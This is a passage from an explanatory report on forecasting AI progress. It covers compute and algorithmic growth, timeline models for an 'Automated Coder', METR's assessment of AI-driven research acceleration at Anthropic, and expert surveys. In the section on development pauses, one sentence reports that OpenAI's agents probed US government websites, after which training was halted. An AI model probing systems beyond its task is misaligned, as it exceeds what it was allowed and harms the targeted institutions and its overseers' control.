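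error = unavoidable error + a ÷ N^p + b ÷ D^q

Here a, b, p and q are constants. The researchers then let each parameter and each token count for a fixed percentage more every year. They chose the percentages that best fit the results of language models released from 2012 to 2023, and found that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every eight months.

Prices give a similar figure. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. The paper then limited the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition, and adjusted for cheaper hardware, which left a decline of about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this result with the earlier estimate. But these prices are for using models, and efficiency in use may not improve at the same rate as efficiency in training.

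Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, used their capability scores to estimate sixfold progress a year from better methods. To isolate that effect, they measured how much extra compute improves capability when the methods stay the same, using three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained in several sizes with one recipe. The estimate was fourfold a year with Llama 2 and twentyfold with Llama 3.1. Extra compute had improved the Llama 3.1 models less, so better methods accounted for more of the progress across all models in that estimate.

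The highest estimates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. For each of a series of scores on a combined benchmark index, Scher found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to show how fast the compute required was falling. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement was 57-fold. Individual lines ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, and several were fitted to only two or three models.

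Scher measured catch-up progress, or how quickly later developers match an earlier result with less compute. These developers can train their models on the output of the stronger model that reached it first. A frontier developer has no stronger model to copy, so its efficiency may improve more slowly. In the comments on Scher's full post, a critic added that developers increasingly tune models to benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to use. Scher's overall guess for catch-up progress over the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

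Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an opinionated newsletter article, estimates about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. This includes the training that produces reasoning models, which older estimates mostly missed. The article calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the estimate might change from day to day.

Suppose spending has reached its ceiling and compute grows only 1.53-fold a year. If algorithmic progress continued at threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.6-fold a year instead of 13.5-fold, and gains that now take one year would take about 1.7. With tenfold algorithmic progress, they would take about 1.4 years. But if algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to compute, they would take about 3.5 years at either rate. Whether algorithmic progress is now threefold or tenfold therefore matters less for 2050 than whether it depends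 on growing compute.

### How far better methods depend on more compute

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence of such a dependence. They tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

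Two other changes gave larger gains as compute increased. One was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer design that today's language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. When the researchers extrapolated their results to 2023, they could account for a roughly 3,400-fold gain, and these two changes made up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

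According to the Epoch newsletter, a Transformer in the experiments was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If that pattern continued, a developer whose compute grew 4.5-fold a year would see the advantage widen about 1.9-fold a year without inventing anything. If compute grew 1.53-fold a year, the advantage would widen only 1.2-fold. A researcher would record the widening advantage as algorithmic progress if they compared new models with LSTMs, but not if they compared them with early Transformers.

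The models in these experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and the researchers extended the results across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The newsletter article also points out that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Its author thinks better data is the more likely cause. So algorithmic progress probably does depend on compute, though perhaps not entirely.

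### A forecast with slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. In their theory, the horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the gain from better algorithms. Research raises A according to an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

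dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The left side is how fast A increases, and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A shows that its growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If A grows too fast, A^β rises faster than E^λ and the growth rate falls. If A grows too slowly, the growth rate increases. It settles where the two rise together:

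growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Algorithms therefore keep improving at a steady rate only if compute for experiments keeps growing. These are logarithmic growth rates, so when two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. The horizon grows by ε × (growth of C + growth of A), where ε is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute with unchanged algorithms. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total compute, then

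growth of horizon = ε × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of compute

Both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. The paper's appendix gives ε as about 0.45 and λ ÷ β as about 0.95. With those values, if compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the horizon doubles about every six months, close to the long-run trend that METR measured. If compute grows 1.53-fold a year, the horizon doubles only every 22 months.

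The researchers used two model families, Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test whether ε is constant. The models within each family were trained with much the same methods but different amounts of compute. If the theory is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in both families. A fit with one shared slope explained 91% of the variation, or 95% after correcting for models trained on too much or too little data for their size. The lines flattened slightly at the high end. Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, and the researchers considered the evidence supportive but not decisive.

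The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its own compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. A one-month horizon at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

The slowdown delays milestones at 80% reliability more than those at 50%, because more of the growth they require falls in the slow period. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, it trails by 2.3 doublings. That is a lag of 14 months when the horizon doubles every six months, but more than four years when it doubles every 22 months. Allowing for the flattening in the test data lengthens the delays further, so that a one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes seven years late instead of two.

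OpenAI has since raised its computing plans. The Information put OpenAI's computing costs at $350 billion in the title of its article. At 2025 prices, the capacity that OpenAI now expects to have in 2027 would cost about $460 billion from 2028 to 2030. The newer plans shorten the delays, because more compute by 2030 means a longer horizon by then. They also bring spending closer to any ceiling, but progress would be at a higher level when the ceiling slowed it.

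METR's newer results have moved the dates even earlier. From 12 hours in February 2026, a horizon of one working month is about 3.8 doublings away. At METR's doubling times of 131 and 196 days, AI would reach it in mid-2027 or early 2028, by about the time the projected slowdown begins. The faster progress since 2024 is also hard to reconcile with the theory, under which the horizon can grow faster only if compute does. OpenAI's total capacity did triple in 2025, so the theory may still hold, but a fixed link between compute and the horizon seems less certain than when the paper appeared.

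The timing of a slowdown is uncertain too. Whitfill et al. assume that progress responds to compute almost immediately. A commenter on Nesov's essay expected a lag of two or three years, because companies would learn to use their existing chips and staff better.

The main objection to the forecast is that its research equation leaves out labour, including any research that AI does. The researchers acknowledge this, but they assume that a shortage of compute holds research back, which rules out a rapid burst of progress from AI improving its own software. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the equation and give labour two-thirds of the weight. This changes the result only slightly because OpenAI's staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%.

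The same equation gives a very different result if AI systems count as researchers. If the effective research workforce grew tenfold a year, algorithms would improve more than fourfold a year, even with no growth in compute for experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. This measures usage, and the value of the resulting discoveries may be growing far more slowly. AI systems doing research also need chips, both to run on and to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

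## Models that produce a date for advanced AI

Some forecasters combine the trends in compute, algorithms and AI-assisted research in one model that produces a date. They project effective compute year by year, estimate how much a milestone would require, and find when the projection reaches that amount. The inputs are uncertain, so the modeller gives each one a range. A computer draws a value from every range, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. If a quarter of the runs reach the milestone by the end of 2030, the model's probability of arrival by then is 25%.

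The amount of compute that advanced AI would need is the hardest input to estimate, because nobody has built such a system. For chip sales and construction costs, modellers have records to work from.

### From brains to economies

In *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI). TAI is AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of her anchors was the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Running at 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second for about 30 years, or a billion seconds, comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Another was all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most of the weight to anchors between these two, which estimated the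 computation needed to train a neural network comparable to the brain. Her median forecast for the arrival of TAI was about 2050.

Cotra's growth rates have turned out too low. She assumed that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, price-performance would double every two and a half years, and better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years. Together these raise effective compute about 2.5-fold a year. The recent rates from the previous section, 4.5-fold a year for compute and threefold for algorithms, multiply to 13.5-fold a year. A 10,000-fold increase takes ten years at her rate and three and a half at the recent one. By 2022 she had moved her own median forecast to about 2040.

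Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) replaces a single threshold with gradual automation. In his model, AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of the early 2020s, and AI able to do a fifth of them, weighted by economic value, would need about 10,000 times less. AI that takes over some research tasks speeds up the remaining progress. His median estimate for the time between AI that can do a fifth of the tasks and AI that can do all of them is about three years.

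Even the lower of Davidson's two requirements, 10³² FLOP, now looks high as a guide to when AI starts to matter for research. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If algorithms improved tenfold a year for three years, which is a high estimate, the same training would be equivalent to only 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Yet by late 2026 there was evidence that AI was already speeding up research a good deal. The requirement may have been wrong, or AI may be able to help researchers a lot long before it can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work.

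Epoch AI's GATE (2025) combined a compute projection with a model of the whole economy. Investors in the model choose how much to spend on AI by looking ahead to what automation will earn, so spending is an output instead of an input. Spending is also where the model differs most from events. It has investors spend $25 trillion at once, about 25 times what the world was on course to spend on AI in 2026.

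The AI Futures Project kept Davidson's research loop but based its requirement on the performance of existing AI. The first version of its model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, mainly because it estimated that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

### Three ways to locate the Automated Coder

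*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a leading company would keep for coding even if that meant losing its human engineers. The forecast uses three methods, or anchors, to estimate the effective compute that such an AI requires.

The time-horizon anchor extrapolates METR's measure of task length as effective compute grows, until it reaches a length at which AI could replace engineers. Nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough. The projected date also depends heavily on whether the horizon grows exponentially or faster.

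For the revenue anchor, the authors related the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to its ECI score. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the ECI was rising by 15 points a year, so simple extrapolation gives tenfold growth every year. They expected growth to slow and assumed five- to sevenfold a year, so each tenfold rise would take 14 to 17 months instead of 12. They then guessed what a company's annualized revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder.

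Revenue can grow for reasons unrelated to coding ability, such as when a company uses more of its chips to serve customers or raises its margins. Industry totals are even harder to interpret. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share rises, the industry's growth rate rises too, even if neither company speeds up.

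The modellers gave most weight to the third anchor, coding uplift. They treat programming as many tasks of different difficulty and assume that the share AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute increases. They use today's uplift and its rate of increase to place the curve, then find the point at which a company would do better with AI alone than with people alone.

The model's curve has a maximum above 100%, so AI eventually masters every task. If the maximum were exactly 100%, people would always be better at something important, which the paper considers unrealistic. That may be right, but it is a judgement about the far end of the curve, where nobody has data.

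### Working out the uplift date

The simple version needs only three numbers: Kokotajlo's present uplift of 2, his required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, this puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Every month added to the doubling time delays it by more than four months.

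| Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | Date if 20× is required | Date if 32× is required |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | May 2027 | June 2027 |
| 3.5 months | November 2027 | January 2028 |
| 5 months | May 2028 | September 2028 |
| 10 months | Early 2030 | Autumn 2030 |

The two-month figure comes directly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which average uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings. But the later survey followed Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually capable for its date. Correcting for that lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months partly because Lifland and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt both thought growth was slower.

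Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they exaggerate every gain by the same proportion, the doubling time stays the same, because correcting for this reduces both 0.25 and 3 by that proportion. But if they exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive, the true doubling time is longer than the estimate. METR (2026) had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that people answer such questions badly. A doubling time of ten months is therefore hard to rule out, and it would add almost two years to Kokotajlo's date.

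### One model and three forecasts

Each of the three authors chose his own inputs, weighted the anchors, ran the full model and then adjusted the result by judgement. Their August forecasts for the Automated Coder were:

| Author | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
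| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is six months earlier than the date his simple calculation gives. In the full model, the doubling time of uplift shortens as AI takes over more tasks, and AI's help with research makes effective compute grow faster. He moved the model's result only one month earlier, because events had been moving at roughly three-quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*.

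Halstead reduced the model's 70% chance of arrival by January 2030 to 60% because he suspected that AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill and limit its usefulness to engineers. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which in the model improves in step with algorithms. He had also moved the earlier model's date for a somewhat stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and he still thought 2030 was the better estimate.

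The 10th percentiles are within five months of one another, but the 90th percentiles are more than 40 years apart. All three authors have much the same fast scenario, in which current growth continues. The late dates differ because a simulated run that hasn't reached the milestone before spending slows can take decades more to get there, and the authors disagree about how likely that is.

Kokotajlo found it encouraging that all three anchors gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weak evidence for that date, because one person chose the inputs for all three and they all use the same projection of effective compute. The authors acknowledge that they may have leaned towards values that confirmed their views. They tried to choose their inputs without looking at the results, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before setting his.

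### When research feeds on itself

All these dates depend on how much AI speeds up its own development. The research equation in the previous section related algorithmic progress to the compute available for experiments. Now suppose instead that AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more researchers or more capable ones, so research labour L grows in proportion to software quality A:

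dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) L^λ, with L ∝ A

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

As before, λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is greater than β, each improvement raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, growth stays exponential. If λ is smaller, the new AI researchers can't make up for ideas becoming harder to find, and growth slows.

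If β is 1 and λ is 1.2, software's growth rate rises by 15% each time software becomes twice as good, so the next doubling takes 13% less time. If the first doubling takes eight months, the equation gives infinitely good software in about five years. The equation must stop being accurate before then, but progress could become extremely fast first. If λ is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. Whether progress speeds up or slows down therefore depends on a small change in an exponent that nobody can measure well.

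The condition for progress to accelerate is stricter when research also depends on experiments. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, only half of λ applies to labour, so with a fixed stock of chips λ must be more than twice β. Whitfill and colleagues estimate λ at 0.95 times β, which meets neither condition. A feedback loop too weak to meet them can still speed up research while compute keeps growing, but the pace then settles at a higher level instead of rising without limit.

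Faster coding also speeds up only part of research. A reader of METR researcher Thomas Kwa's analysis of Anthropic's code output described an extreme case in which half of a team's time goes to coding, half goes to work that AI can't speed up, and every result needs fixed amounts of both. Instant coding would then only double the team's output. This is why the AI Futures Model includes "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, as a separate ability.

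In August the modellers also added a delay they had left out. A better algorithm cannot help an AI researcher until the company has trained a new model with it, which takes time. The change lowered the probability of very rapid progress after the Automated Coder arrives.

### The evidence from Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about this loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, examined data on unreleased models, computing power and staff numbers, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

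METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

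Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR also thought causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

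The result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of about 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and adding newer internal models raised this to 1.9. Two or three models above the old trend are better evidence than one, but they can't establish that the pace will keep rising.

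Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster algorithms must be improving if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from both compute and algorithms, and growth in compute had not sped up, so algorithms must account for the whole increase. They must improve three times as fast as before if the two contribute equally, or 2.5 times as fast if algorithms contribute two-thirds. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

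Algorithmic progress in turn depends on labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments does not rise, speeding up progress by a given factor requires labour productivity to rise by the square of that factor. Cotra allowed for progress two to three times as fast, which requires labour to be four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so productivity has to keep growing to hold the new pace. She therefore settled on labour being about ten times as productive, but warned that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

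In informal polls, Anthropic staff with access to the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The result matches Cotra's figure, but METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Respondents put little effort into their answers, and an individual's productivity gain doesn't carry over in full to the company.

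Anthropic published a more systematic measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The share shows that AI is taking over tasks, but it doesn't measure how much sooner the next model will arrive as a result.

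In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI was making research significantly faster overall, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

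Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He also reported METR's view that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

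The case that AI contributes substantially to AI research is now fairly strong, at least at one company. This doesn't establish that λ exceeds β, because AI could double the pace of research once and the pace could then stay level. To conclude that λ exceeds β, a forecaster would need to see the pace keep rising while the number of chips grew no faster than before. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

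### The revision of November 2026

METR's findings were far outside what the AI Futures modellers had expected. In November, Lifland and colleagues inferred from them that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Attributing 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives about the same figure. Even under Kokotajlo's version of the August model, which was the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

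They turned to a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, and tried several ways of estimating when it would arrive. This is roughly the point when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| August model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
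| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date comes from running the old model and discarding every simulation that didn't match METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's version, less than 4% of runs would survive. These runs use assumptions at the fast end of the range, so they produce early dates. If METR's estimate actually reflects something missing from the model, such as a single large gain from a new training method, the surviving runs will be too fast. Requiring runs to also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May moved the date later.

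The authors considered it likely that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive in 2027. Zvi put the chance somewhat below 50%. The authors looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no firm conclusion, which makes any date from the corrected version hard to trust.

The forecasts have moved in both directions within a year. The December 2025 model moved the predicted date for the automation of coding several years later. In April, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Forecasts ought to change with new evidence, but changes this large are a reason to treat any single version as provisional.

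### Errors that outside critics found

In 2025 a physicist writing as titotal published a critique of the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. One part of that model allowed the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. All the doubling times then add up to ten times the first. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at one second or twelve hours. The model could therefore give an early date almost regardless of how capable AI was at the time, even though the starting horizon looked like an important input.

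The critique also found that a graph the authors had posted did not show a typical run of their model. Another part of the model predicted when AI would master RE-Bench, the set of research engineering tasks, but its dates differed from those implied by the time horizon. The authors accepted both points, withdrew one of their arguments for faster growth, and paid titotal $500 for finding errors. They still consider faster-than-exponential growth likely, but in the August model they give most weight to uplift, where the choice of curve matters less.

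An outside critic found these problems only after the scenario had become famous. Sarma and colleagues argue that such influential models need the scrutiny that climate and macroeconomic models receive. They want independent teams to test the main assumptions, vary the inputs openly and compare predictions with results. The AI Futures Project makes outside checks easier by letting anyone change its model's inputs online and by publishing its revisions, but no institution is responsible for doing those checks.

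### The case for several decades

Erdil (2025), then at Epoch AI, made a very different forecast in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. His median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten. Many of his colleagues expected it sooner.

Erdil preferred revenue to measures of intelligence, because nobody knows how intelligent a system must be to do all remote work. US jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in wages. He scaled this up to the world, adjusting down for countries with fewer such jobs, and got $20 trillion. Nvidia's revenue would reach that level in seven or eight years if it kept growing at its long-run exponential rate.

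He expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and has doubled at most twice since, after inflation. In his middle forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. If the first of seven doublings takes a year, the seventh takes eight and a half years, and all seven take 26 years instead of the seven years they would take at a constant growth rate.

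Erdil also doubted that AI could speed up research by improving software alone. He argued that a researcher's job is messier than writing code, that experiments need chips and data, and that many algorithmic improvements work only in large models. He estimated about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster over the following decade while the stock of compute no more than doubled. He expected no substantial acceleration of any kind until AI had automated much of the economy.

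If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic sped up long before AI had automated much of the economy, which contradicts that last expectation. But a twofold acceleration at a company whose compute is still growing is much smaller than the tenfold one he thought unlikely. By Todd's figures, frontier companies' revenue growth was still increasing in early 2026. This counts against an immediate slowdown, though Erdil's forecast depends on what happens over many doublings.

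His argument about the compute needed to run AI is harder to dismiss. He expected AI to need at least as much computation as the people it replaced, and thought a natural time for it to overtake human labour was when its total compute exceeded that of all human brains. Eight billion brains, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, perform about 8 × 10²⁴. If chip sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's AI chips would reach that total around 2032. Under the previous sections' assumptions, however, buyers would have to spend roughly $25 trillion on chips and data centres in 2031 alone, about as much as GATE calculated to be optimal and far more than investors have been willing to risk. If spending levels off, AI chips will reach that total much later.

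The comparison is loose, since nobody knows whether AI will need more or less computation than a brain for the same work. An Automated Coder also needs to replace only the engineers at one company, which takes a tiny fraction of that compute. Erdil's 20 years and Kokotajlo's 15 months are forecasts of different things, and both could be roughly right if AI can do research well long before it can do everyone's job. But Kokotajlo expects automated research to lead quickly to AI that can do the other jobs, while Erdil expects it to run into shortages of chips and data.

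### Dates that assume nobody slows down

All the AI Futures dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, which they did not do in 2026. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts, for two weeks in August. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, after its agents probed US government websites, OpenAI halted training of its latest models until it had more safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

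Pauses this short hardly change the result, since two weeks is about 2% of the 21 months in Kokotajlo's simple calculation. Anthropic finished training two more internal models between August and October, the period in which METR measured the acceleration. By December, Zvi's *AI #197* was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, so OpenAI's halt had not delayed a new release for long.

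A lasting agreement to slow down would delay the forecast date far more. If every leading developer worked at half speed from August 2026, the 21 months of work left before the Automated Coder would take 42, and it would arrive in early 2030 instead of May 2028. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and he later set out what legislation should include. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it.

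A forecast of what will actually happen has to account for the chance of such a slowdown. Lifland's August median gives a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 if nobody holds development back. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it past that date, the overall chance falls to 40%. The authors leave this step to the reader because they think a forecast of what is technically possible is more useful to people deciding whether to intervene.

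The condition also makes the forecast harder to test. If governments or companies deliberately slow development and no Automated Coder exists by 2030, its absence won't show whether the model was wrong. The forecasters are urging an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and if they succeed, nobody will be able to check how accurate their dates were.

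## Surveys, forecasting panels and scenario exercises

The AI Futures authors put different personal estimates into the same model and got dates years apart. Surveys and forecasting panels collect personal estimates directly, often from hundreds of people, most of whom have never built a model of AI progress. The result depends on who replies, how the organisers word the question and how they combine the answers. For events that may be decades away, wording alone can change the estimated date by more than half a century.

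### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same questions four times. The table gives the year by which their combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and of full automation of labour, which covers every occupation.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
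| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round of the survey, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covers the next two. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, as Portfolio reported, more than 18 months after the respondents answered. They had made their forecasts two months before Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached a time horizon of one hour.

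The forecast date for HLMI hardly changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year. This more likely reflects a change of opinion than a change in who was surveyed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT between the last two surveys, and although the team widened its invitations from two leading conferences to six conferences and journals, researchers from the new venues gave similar answers to the rest.

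Researchers' forecasts for narrower steps changed much less than their forecasts for the final goal. In 2022 and 2023, the team asked when AI could do each of 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Between the two surveys, the predicted dates moved one year earlier on average. Compared with 2016, the forecasts for 15 of 18 repeated tasks had moved later.

A separate 2019 survey, described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also put the 50% date at 2060. It can't serve as a data point between the 2016 and 2022 surveys because its organisers changed many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

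Some critics suspect that forecasters always put advanced AI at a comfortable distance. Sarma and colleagues cite a small historical dataset in which people tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were asked. The HLMI results don't fit that pattern over the whole period. The 50% date was 45 years away in 2016, 37 in 2022, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024, so the distance shrank by 27 years in eight years. But the last two figures fall within the 15-to-25-year range, and only later rounds can show whether the distance keeps shrinking.

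In the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The AI Futures modellers expect a much faster transition. Combining the modellers' early dates with the survey respondents' slow aftermath would mix two incompatible views of how AI research works.

### Who replies

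About 21% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2016 responded. The rate was 15% in 2023 and 10% in the latest round, when the team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies. It then removed the replies from people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580.

A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who worry little about AI's risks may not have opened the invitation. Grace and her colleagues had checked for this kind of bias and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they could only compare traits they knew for everyone they invited, and they didn't know everyone's opinions about the future of AI.

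With a 10% response rate, even a moderate difference in opinion between people who replied and people who didn't would change the result. Suppose those who replied give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and those who didn't would have given it 30%. The average for everyone invited would be 32%, and it would not reach 50% until well after 2042. The bias could also run the other way.

The invitation list is a likely source of bias. The team takes names from venues where the frontier AI companies publish less than they used to, so those companies' researchers are probably underrepresented. These researchers know the most about unreleased models, but their employers gain from optimism about AI.

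In each of the first three surveys, researchers who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who had studied in North America. A change in the proportions of these groups could therefore move the combined date even if nobody changed their mind. The researchers are also experts in building AI, which is a different skill from forecasting it.

### Fixing the year or the probability

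A survey can ask for the chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist in 20 years, or for the number of years until that chance reaches 50%. Someone with a settled view should give consistent answers, because both questions concern points on the same probability curve. AI Impacts randomly assigns half of its respondents to each version.

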